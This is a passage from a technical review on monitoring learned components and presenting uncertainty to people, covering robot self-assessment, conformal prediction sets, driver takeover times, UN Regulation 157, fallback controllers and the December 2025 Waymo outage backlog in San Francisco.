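A robot operator often needs a prediction for a whole task, such as whether the robot can cross a damaged building. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, build on a framework by Israelsen called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It divides the assessment into five questions:

- Did the software interpret the operator's command correctly?
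- Does its model of the world match reality?
- How good is its planning method compared with a trusted one?
- Will the plan achieve the outcome that the operator wants?
- How did the robot do on similar tasks before?

By 2024, researchers had fully implemented and validated only the checks on planning and outcome. For the outcome check, the software simulates the task many times and compares each result z with the lowest acceptable result z*. It then computes two sums, where P(z) is the share of runs with that result:

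U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over results at or above z*

L = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over results at or below z*

The published score is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/L)). Since the sums U and L can't be negative, the score never falls below 0.5, yet the display shows "bad" and "very bad" only for scores below 0.4. The formula is probably missing a logarithm. With log(U/L) in place of U/L, the score becomes U / (U + L), which runs from 0 to 1.

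Suppose an operator wants at least three parcels delivered, and 80% of the simulated runs deliver exactly three. If the other runs deliver two, U is 0.8, L is 0.2, and the corrected score is 0.80, which the display labels "very good" confidence. If the other runs deliver none, L rises to 0.6 and the score falls to 0.57, or "fair". The chance of success is 80% in both cases. The label reflects how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen, but an operator could easily mistake it for a probability.

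The same label can stand for different values in different systems. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) used a scale from −1 to 1. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, its "very good" began at about 0.88, compared with 0.75 in the 2024 study.

The 2022 study tested how such reports affect decisions. In an online experiment, 155 people had to get a simulated robot across a map with craters that ended the task. They could let the robot drive or drive it themselves, which slightly reduced their bonus with every move. Before some tasks, they saw a statement of the robot's confidence, such as "good" or "very bad". The software computed this statement from 100 simulated runs for some participants and chose it at random for others.

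Participants had fewer failures when they saw computed confidence statements than when they saw none (Cramér's V = 0.22, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1). Whether the robot drove well or made random moves half the time had a larger effect (V = 0.35). Participants took more control when the stated confidence was low. However, they abandoned more tasks when they saw a statement, so some of the reduction in failures may have come from giving up. Their reported trust did not rise significantly.

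### Updating the prediction during a task

A prediction made at the start can soon be out of date, for example if debris falls across the route. Rerunning all the simulations at every step would take too much computing time, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, rerun them only when something unexpected happens. They first tested this on a simulated delivery task, and the 2024 work added trials with a real robot.

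The software compares measurements, such as the robot's position, with the values its model predicted. It computes a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If predictions follow a bell curve and the robot is two standard deviations from its expected position, the index is 0.046. When the index is low enough, the software runs new simulations and updates its report.

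The software uses the lowest index among the measurements it monitors, so false triggers from each measurement add up, as they do for the drone monitor's four image checks. New simulations also help only if the model now includes whatever caused the surprise. For example, if the robot's map does not show the fallen debris, the simulated robot will still drive through it.

The trigger responded to unexpected observations in the trials. The 2024 study involved people only in a small demonstration, though, so it provides little evidence about operators' decisions.

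*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, describes software that tracks whether the assumptions behind a robot's design still hold, and uses this to estimate the chance of success before and during a task. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add a second check that estimates whether the first prediction is correct. An operator could then see that the robot's estimated chance of success is 80% but that this estimate is doubtful, though the second check can also be wrong.

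### Added glances and effort

Watching an indicator takes time away from watching the road. In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, drivers directed about 12% of their gaze at the heartbeat display before the takeover request. They found fewer targets on the tablet than the other group, even in clear air, and reported significantly more effort. The other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Several drivers disliked having to check the display constantly for changes, although it flashed red whenever the heart rate rose.

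Seppelt and Lee found the opposite. In rain, their drivers answered spoken questions faster with the display (2.9 seconds) than without it (4.1 seconds), and just as accurately. The results may differ because searching a tablet competes with the display for the driver's eyes, while listening to questions does not. Drivers of automated cars are likely to look at phones, so the tablet result seems more realistic.

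Drivers may also stop checking an indicator that rarely changes. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Large and colleagues, in which people missed changes after watching an uncertainty display for a long time. Kunze's thesis therefore develops a peripheral-vision display that should need fewer direct glances.

### False reassurance

An indicator can also wrongly show that all is well. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier icing experiment, tested accurate and inaccurate displays with 27 pilots who each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Either display helped when its information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar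 icing.

In Conlon and colleagues' 2022 study, participants tended to hand control to the robot when its stated confidence was high, even when the statement was random. They had little other information to judge by, because unexplored parts of the map were dark.

An indicator can do harm if it misses too many failures, because drivers may watch the road less when it is green. Suppose drivers look at the road 40% of the time without an indicator, 60% when it is red and 20% when it is green. If it is red during 80% of failures, drivers will be looking at the road in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of them, which is better than without it. If it is red during only a third of failures, they will be looking in about 33%, which is worse. With these figures, the indicator must be red during more than 50% of failures to be better than none. The internal-state monitor that Dario and colleagues tested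 missed at least 66% of the errors on damaged runway images, so it would fall below this threshold.

Real drivers may not relax so much. Those with the heartbeat display kept glancing at it even at its calmest, and they did not report more trust than the others. But their session lasted only 20 minutes, and all had heard beforehand that the automation could fail. The drivers in Helldin and colleagues' experiment did look away for longer, which is a benefit if the bars are accurate but leaves the driver less prepared if they are wrong.

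### Indicators that were accurate by construction

In several of these experiments, the researchers controlled both the hazard and the indicator. Kunze and colleagues calculated the heart rate directly from the fog they had programmed, with no network or monitor involved, and they placed the only failure in the thickest fog, so the indicator was certain to signal it. Seppelt and Lee knew the braking limit exactly because they had set it. Their display did worst in rain, where it depended on the same failing radar as the cruise control.

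The robot in the 2022 study also had an advantage, because its simulations used the same rules of movement as the task. But as Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations assumed normal driving even for the robots that made random moves half the time, so those robots' computed statements would have been too optimistic.

The benefits measured in these experiments are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a real monitor. A network's confidence may stay high in fog, or fall on a clear road where the network is right. Designers could measure how far a real monitor's benefits differ from these results by recording its output and playing it back to drivers in a simulator. They would need to include failures during which the indicator stays green and compare them with the same failures without any indicator.

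The wording displayed when no warning is active also matters. A monitor that checks only brightness and blur can support the message "camera image clear" but not "system confident", because it would not detect an overturned truck.

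## Showing uncertainty to people who decide case by case

A radiologist reading a scan, a volunteer labelling photographs and a person asking a chatbot about a symptom each get one answer at a time and can reject it. Unlike a driver, they can often stop to think, so a display can give them a list of alternatives, a probability or a hedged sentence instead of just a warning. Most experiments on such displays measured accuracy, and fewer measured time or trust.

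### Short lists and fixed lists

A prediction set offers alternatives to the model's first guess, and its length indicates how uncertain the model is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of whether the length matters, with 450 people recruited online. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence.

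For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers chose the error level so that both kinds of list would contain the true label about equally often. Participants could pick any label, on the list or not, and learned the correct answer after each trial. In the table, d is the difference in average accuracy divided by its standard deviation.

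| Task | Sets with the true label | Average set size | Model's first guess correct | Gain over no help (d) | Gain over three labels (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.68 | 83% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.49 | 67% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98% | 1.82 | 91% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. On emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with sets, modestly higher than the 55.4% with three labels, but the model's first guess alone would have scored 67%. The model also scored higher than the assisted participants on names, but not on objects.

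The sets helped most when they contained a single label. When the researchers lengthened the emotion sets to an average of 2.77 labels, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of the same length, but fewer sets had only one label. Much of the benefit therefore came from cases in which the model was confident, rather than those a monitor is meant to catch.

Sets had no consistent effect on speed. People given sets classified names much faster than people without help, but the unassisted group was fastest at classifying emotions.

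Participants chose a label from the set in 92% to 99% of cases, close to the coverage they had been told to expect. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may better convey when to trust them. However, people who could not tell which sets to trust would produce the same figures if they chose from the set about as often as the stated coverage (probability matching).

### Familiar and damaged photographs

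All the test items in that trial came from the same source as the calibration examples. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) also included unfamiliar items. In that study, 600 people each labeled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool. Four were ordinary, and 12 had severe artificial blur, frost or snow.

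Participants saw either no predictions, the network's top guess, its ten most likely labels, or a prediction set meant to include the correct label 95% of the time. The network's confidence appeared with all predictions except the sets. The researchers also sorted the images by difficulty for the network and by the size of their prediction sets.

On hard but undamaged images with sets of about eight labels, people's estimated accuracy was 74% with the set, 65% with ten labels and 56% with a single guess, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When the sets had about 52 labels, accuracy with the set was only 53%. On easy damaged images, accuracy was lowest with the set, at 80% compared with 90% for the single guess, even though every display contained the right answer.

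The table shows the hard damaged images. "Label shown" is how often the display contained the true label.

| Display | Sets of about 30: label shown | People's accuracy | Sets of about 91: label shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top guess | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Ten likeliest labels | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

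When people could recognise few of the images themselves, seeing the set nearly doubled their accuracy. On the images with the longest sets, unassisted people were right about half the time, while the network's first guess was right only one time in ten. Showing the set for those images did not improve accuracy, and the shorter displays reduced it, presumably because they drew people away from answers they would otherwise have found. The two groups contain different images, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of set length.

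The sets for these damaged images still contained the true label 90% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues report coverage of around 80% on other selections of damaged images. Their experiment therefore tests whether people can use long sets that maintain their coverage, not whether people notice when coverage drops. With ten images in each group, a few unusual ones could have shifted the results.

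After the task, participants stated how much they would pay to use their display again. The averages ranged only from $1.70 to $1.84 across displays, about twice what the displays had added to their earnings. In a smaller experiment by Babbar and colleagues (2022), people reported more trust in sets than in single guesses. The experiment had only 15 people per group and so had little chance of detecting a difference in accuracy, which means it does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

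### Removing the option to disagree

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested a stricter design in which people must choose from the set. 2,751 people made 194,407 choices about noisy images in 16 categories. A strict version offered only the labels in the set, and a lenient one added "Other". If the set was empty, both versions allowed any label.

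People were more accurate with the strict version, which made them choose from the set, at every error level worth considering. Unassisted, they were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 85% of the time. The strict version's advantage makes sense because, at 90% coverage, the set omits the correct answer in only 10 of 100 cases. Choosing outside the set can help only in those cases and is always wrong in the other 90.

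The strict design also gives engineers a clear quantity to optimise, which is people's overall accuracy. Suppose sets with 95% coverage are long, and people find the true label in 88% of the sets that contain it. Their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.88 = 84%. If people find the true label in 95% of the sets that contain it when the sets are shorter and have 90% coverage, accuracy rises to 86%. If they find it in 99% of such sets when the sets are very short and have 80% coverage, accuracy falls to 79%. The best error level therefore depends on the people as well as the model.

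To find that level with few trials, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the true label from a long set would also pick it from any shorter set that contains it. Their 120 calibration images allow 120 possible cut-offs. Under this assumption, one answer at the middle cut-off also shows whether the person would have picked the true label at half or more of the others, so about seven answers can replace 120. No experiment can check the assumption for an individual choice, but on average people chose more accurately from smaller sets unless the images were very easy.

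Making people choose from the set is dangerous in unfamiliar conditions, because they can't be right more often than the set contains the true label. The sets that contained the true label for only 64% of ImageNet drawings would limit even a perfect human labeller to 64% accuracy.

Showing uncertainty can also do harm in familiar conditions. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Their method keeps the frequency of such cases below a chosen limit. Using human choices from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and this harm, so the most accurate system may not be the best choice for a hospital.

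### What a person can do with an average guarantee

Hullman and colleagues object that nobody has worked out how a person should use a prediction set. Someone who knows how bad each possible error would be can make a decision directly from a calibrated probability, but a set does not indicate which of its labels are more likely.

Suppose a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions receives a set of possible diagnoses that contains psoriasis and melanoma. Sending a melanoma patient home does 100 units of harm, and an unnecessary referral does 5. The doctor should refer the patient if the probability of melanoma is above 5/105, or about 5%. The same set could appear when that probability is 1% and the patient should go home, or when it is 20% and the patient should see a specialist.

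Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which people might fill the gap:

- They might treat all labels in the set as equally likely, which here means a 50% chance of melanoma.
- They might keep their earlier beliefs about the labels in the set and rescale them to add up to the stated coverage.
- They might choose the action with the least bad worst case, which here means always referring.

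A 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues supports the last strategy for a cautious person who knows only the coverage guarantee. No single procedure is correct for someone who wants the best average result. Rescaling also misuses the guarantee, since 95% is the average coverage across sets, not the probability that the set on the screen contains the answer. The emotion task encouraged this mistake by displaying the message "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels.

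The criticism also applies in part to probabilities. If a doctor has felt the lump or heard the patient's history, a probability calibrated only on the photograph is the wrong one for the decision. Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions when the doctor knows nothing beyond what the model uses, and decades of comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas suggest the same. The model outperformed assisted participants on emotions and names, which fits that view.

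They also criticise accuracy as a measure of decisions. A doctor who refers a patient with a 20% chance of melanoma has decided well even if the diagnosis turns out to be psoriasis. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each wrong label was from the correct one in a hierarchy of concepts. But none of the image experiments treated some mistakes as more serious than others, so they don't show whether sets help people avoid the more serious ones.

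The experiments give a partial answer. People who weren't told the best strategy still did better with sets than with fixed lists of similar coverage, and they might not use probabilities ideally either. A short list also saves effort when there are 1,000 labels to search. Well-calibrated probabilities for many labels are hard to obtain, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of labels. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes later work in which people were more accurate with sets built by a different algorithm than with standard conformal sets.

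Neither trial compared prediction sets with properly calibrated probabilities. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the sets contained the true label, but not how likely each label was. Zhang and colleagues showed participants confidence numbers that became unreliable on damaged images. The experiments show that sets can beat weak alternatives, but they don't test whether sets are the best way to inform a person.

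### Hedges in language-model answers

Users of a language model usually see uncertainty only in the wording of the answer, not as a set of possible answers or a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced people's confidence in the system and how often they agreed with it. People's own answers also became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

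A hedge can lower trust without improving decisions. If the system hedged equally often on right and wrong answers, people would agree less with both, and they would gain only where they could find a better answer themselves. For hedges to be useful as a monitor, the system has to base them on a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost before it reaches the user. The study compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

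Changing the wording to match the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. The study mainly measured how people judged the answers, which is closer to trust than to the quality of a final decision. This method also depends on the model's confidence, so it can't warn people about an error that the model makes confidently.

### Uncertain scans and busy readers

The participants in both the trial by Cresswell and colleagues and the forced-choice study were members of the public, and experts may respond differently. In interviews by Lu and colleagues (2022), which Hullman and colleagues summarise, clinicians said they could use prediction sets to rule out a condition that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital because a critical condition was still possible.

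Ruling out a disease requires high coverage for that disease, which an overall guarantee does not provide. Ding and colleagues propose a score in which users give each class a weight. With a weight of 10, a dangerous disease enters the set at a tenth of the probability it would otherwise need, and the overall guarantee still holds. However, the sets become longer or include other diseases less often.

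The guarantee can also mislead clinicians about how much data they need, according to *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). If many hospitals each calibrated with nine scans, the minimum for a 10% error level, about 13% of them would have coverage below 80%.

A simpler display flags the scans on which the model is uncertain. If the reader accepts the model's answer on unflagged scans and decides alone on flagged ones, the benefit is the reader's accuracy on the flagged scans minus the model's. The figures below are illustrative.

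| Situation | Model right on flagged scans | Reader right on flagged scans | Change per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags mark likely errors, reader has time | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| Flags mark likely errors, reader is rushed | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Reader can see no more than the model | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Flags are unrelated to errors | 90% | 80% | −10 |

The third row is a serious possibility. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, even unassisted people did worse on the items for which the model produced long sets, so a flag may send readers the cases on which they are also weakest. Seeing the model's sets can also make people less accurate where the model is weak. For a few objects that the model recognised badly, such as batteries and bandages, people with sets did worse than people without help.

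Radiologists often have information that is not in the image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history improved their assessments, but the probabilities did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and overlooked that the two were partly based on the same evidence. They saw probabilities rather than separate flags, but the results suggest that a flag should prompt the radiologist to open the patient's history before looking at the same image again.

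## Handing over control or falling back

After an alarm, a system can send a takeover request, which prompts a person to resume control, or start a fallback that needs no person. The handover or fallback must finish before the system reaches the hazard.

### The time budget

Suppose a car travels at speed v and its sensors first detect a hazard at distance d. The handover works only if

t_detect + t_notice + t_understand + t_act < d / v,

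where t_detect is the monitor's delay, and the other terms are the time the driver needs to notice the request, understand the scene and complete a manoeuvre. A braking car slows down on the way, so for braking it is more accurate to add up distances:

v × (t_detect + t_driver) + v² / (2a) < d

Here t_driver is the time from the request to the first press of the brake, and a is the deceleration.

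A car travelling at 120 km/h reaches a hazard 200 metres ahead in six seconds. If the monitor takes 0.7 seconds to raise the alarm and the driver takes another three seconds to brake, the car covers 123 metres before it starts to slow. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes another 69 metres, so the car stops 7 metres short of the hazard. If the driver takes four seconds instead, the car hits the hazard at about 74 km/h. At 90 km/h, a driver who took four seconds would stop with 43 metres to spare.

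A persistence rule that delays the alarm by one second does as much harm as a driver who is one second slower.

### How long drivers take

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested the handover in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while drivers did a visual search task on a screen. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a crash in the lane, and a tone and an icon signaled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before impact and half had seven. A comparison group drove by hand without warning.

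| Average result | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | By hand, 5 s | By hand, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Strongest acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

Drivers given two more seconds took at least one second longer to make their first input. Steering times in the seven-second group had a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would first steer after 6.3 seconds, with 0.7 seconds left.

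Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the average takeover time in comparisons within the same study.

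| Change | Effect on takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | No |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | No |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | No |
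| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Yes |

Age had no consistent effect. The practice effect matters because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. A car owner who gets a first urgent request after months without one could be slower to respond than these averages suggest.

Drivers also take longer to resume control when there is no urgency. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when there was no danger. The slowest driver may not have needed 25.7 seconds, but a car at that speed travels about 800 metres in that time.

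Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe. Collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where a slow response has no real consequences.

### A quick response can be a bad one

A driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. Few drivers in the 2013 experiment looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a crash. In the five-second group, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

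Gold and colleagues use maximum acceleration as a measure of quality, because a violent manoeuvre brings the tyres closer to the limit of their grip. Drivers who took over from the automation reached two to three times the acceleration of those already driving manually. Even with seven seconds of warning, they manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers with five. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant at both warning times.

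A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest when a crash is close. The heartbeat display for fog, described earlier, made takeovers safer without making them clearly faster. Handover tests should therefore record the closest approach to a collision, the strongest acceleration and the mirror checks, as well as the time to first input.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

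*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, while the driver does something else. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Keep driving, and suspend films or other activities on its own displays |
| By 4 s | Escalate the request |
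| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop with its hazard lights on |
| After the stop | Switch the system off and stay still until a person moves the car |

During the ten seconds, the car may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it. When it stops after the ten seconds, it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

If the driver responds to the request by taking hold of the wheel, but does not steer or use a pedal, the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off.

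At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request for the driver to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the system detects it. In the meantime, the car has to handle whatever it meets, with an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.

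This is awkward when the alarm concerns the learned component, because the network may have to keep steering for ten seconds after the monitor has flagged it. The regulation allows an immediate stop after a severe failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. An unfamiliar image on working hardware does not clearly count as a severe failure, so the car may need a second way to stay in its lane.

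These are the 2023 rules. The Council of the European Union listed Regulation 157 among those up for amendment in June 2026. That month, the same UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A driverless car cannot rely on a takeover request to anyone inside.

### A simpler controller in reserve

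The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable but hard-to-verify controller with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance, applies the same idea to aircraft with complex functions. The drone that broke off its landings used this kind of design.

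The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and the backup controller can brake at 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car may travel another 6 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore switch while the gap is still at least 56 metres.

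The calculation works only if the measured gap is right. If the measurement comes from the same camera network that has just failed, there is no reliable way to time the monitor's switch to the backup or the backup's braking. A separate radar or laser sensor avoids this problem, at least for obstacles it can detect.

A system can also keep using the learned component but reduce speed. Under Regulation 157, the system's maximum speed depends on what its sensors can do in current conditions. With a detection range of 200 metres, a delay of 0.7 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop in time from about 134 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 80 metres, the limit falls to about 82 km/h. Slowing down gives the system more time, but it does not help a network recognise an object it has never learned. The Waymo car in the flood slowed but still drove into the water.

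Control can pass back and forth repeatedly between the learned controller and the backup. Suppose the backup takes over whenever a car gets within 30 metres of the vehicle ahead. It might widen the gap to 31 metres, return control to the learned controller, and take over again a moment later. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, for example by returning control only above 40 metres, or with a minimum time in the backup mode. Regulation 157 is much stricter, because after a minimum risk manoeuvre nobody can reactivate the system until the next engine start. This makes the system available less often, but a driver who has ignored a takeover request for ten seconds cannot be relied on to answer the next one.

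### When stopping is the hazard

A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. If the system can change lanes, Regulation 157 therefore requires it to stop the car in the least risky place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder. Otherwise, the car stops in its own lane.

Whether the car can reach the shoulder safely depends on what it can detect behind it. If its sensors find no approaching vehicle, the system must assume that one is travelling just beyond their range. When fog or dirt shortens that range, the system must assume the vehicle is closer, which may rule out the lane change. The conditions that trigger the alarm can therefore also keep the car from reaching the shoulder, the best place to stop.

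In a city, a stopped car can block an ambulance. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that "minimal risk condition", the SAE driving standard's term for the end state of a fallback, needs a minimum standard. He suggests that a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not is arguably a level 3 system, which still depends on a person, rather than level 4. A draft amendment to a parallel UN technical regulation, listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* page, may instead loosen the wording, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

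### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic signals. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic that was already jammed.

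In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 829 vehicles operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo.

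To see how such a backlog forms, suppose 1,000 cars each send a request after every ten minutes of driving, or 100 requests a minute in total. Forty staff who take 30 seconds per request can handle 80 a minute. The queue grows by 20 a minute at first, then more slowly, because waiting cars send no new requests. It levels off when 800 cars are moving and 200 are waiting.

| Driving time between requests | Requests a minute at the start | Cars standing still once the queue settles | Wait, including the answer |
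|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 10 | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |

On the ordinary day in the first row, the staff have eight times the capacity they need. If cars ran into trouble independently, requests would practically never reach 80 in one minute. But a power cut causes the same trouble for every car at once. A large enough fleet of robots that ask for help when a prediction set is too long would have the same problem.

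Conditions in real traffic can be worse than those in the table, because a stopped car holds up others. Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in order. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A power outage that disables traffic lights can therefore also disable a fallback that depends on a remote worker.

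Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the request rule was also part of the design. Each request was a cautious choice for one car, but the delay it caused depended on how many other cars were waiting.

### What changed afterwards

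Waymo paused its service during the outage and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It said it had set up the confirmation rules during early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It also said software updates would give cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company promised better emergency procedures and updated training for emergency crews.

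Telling the whole fleet about the outage is a sensible remedy, since one fact can settle hundreds of similar requests. In the hypothetical fleet, cutting requests by 20% would bring them down to what the staff can clear, though the staff would need some spare capacity because requests arrive unevenly. But confirmations presumably caught some bad decisions, and Waymo's account gives no figures on how many, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduces safety.

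The Cyprus Mail reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission looked into the incident, and that the DMV said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness. At a commission conference in January 2026, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

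Robotaxis then added to gridlock at San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, despite advance planning and a geofence. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations after recent Waymo disruptions* describes cars that stalled in travel lanes, some reportedly with empty batteries. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and some removals took three to four hours. The mayor asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of travel lanes, share live data with the city and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

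## Evidence that a monitor can be relied on

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent requests for help as designed, but many remained stopped in traffic because the answers came late. Evidence that a monitor raises the right alarms is therefore not enough to show that it makes a system safer.

Safety engineers put the whole argument in a safety case. Hodge and colleagues describe this as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. They say it must be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the system operates.

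### Taking credit for a monitor

Engineers who count on a monitor to make an accident less likely have to show which hazard it covers, how often it misses that hazard, how fast it acts, and how often the person or fallback succeeds after the alarm.

The hazard needs a precise description because some failures cannot be detected from the input. Dario and colleagues divide the causes into use outside the intended conditions, mistakes in development, and physical faults. A check on the approach cone covers only the first of these. If a memory fault corrupts the network's answer to an ordinary image, for example, no check on the image can detect the fault.

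The remaining claims form a chain. The figures below are illustrative and start from 100 dangerous failures of a landing network.

| Step | Success rate | Failures still under control |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the failure | 90% | 90 |
| The alarm comes early enough | 95% | 85.5 |
| The pilot breaks off the approach safely | 98% | 83.8 |

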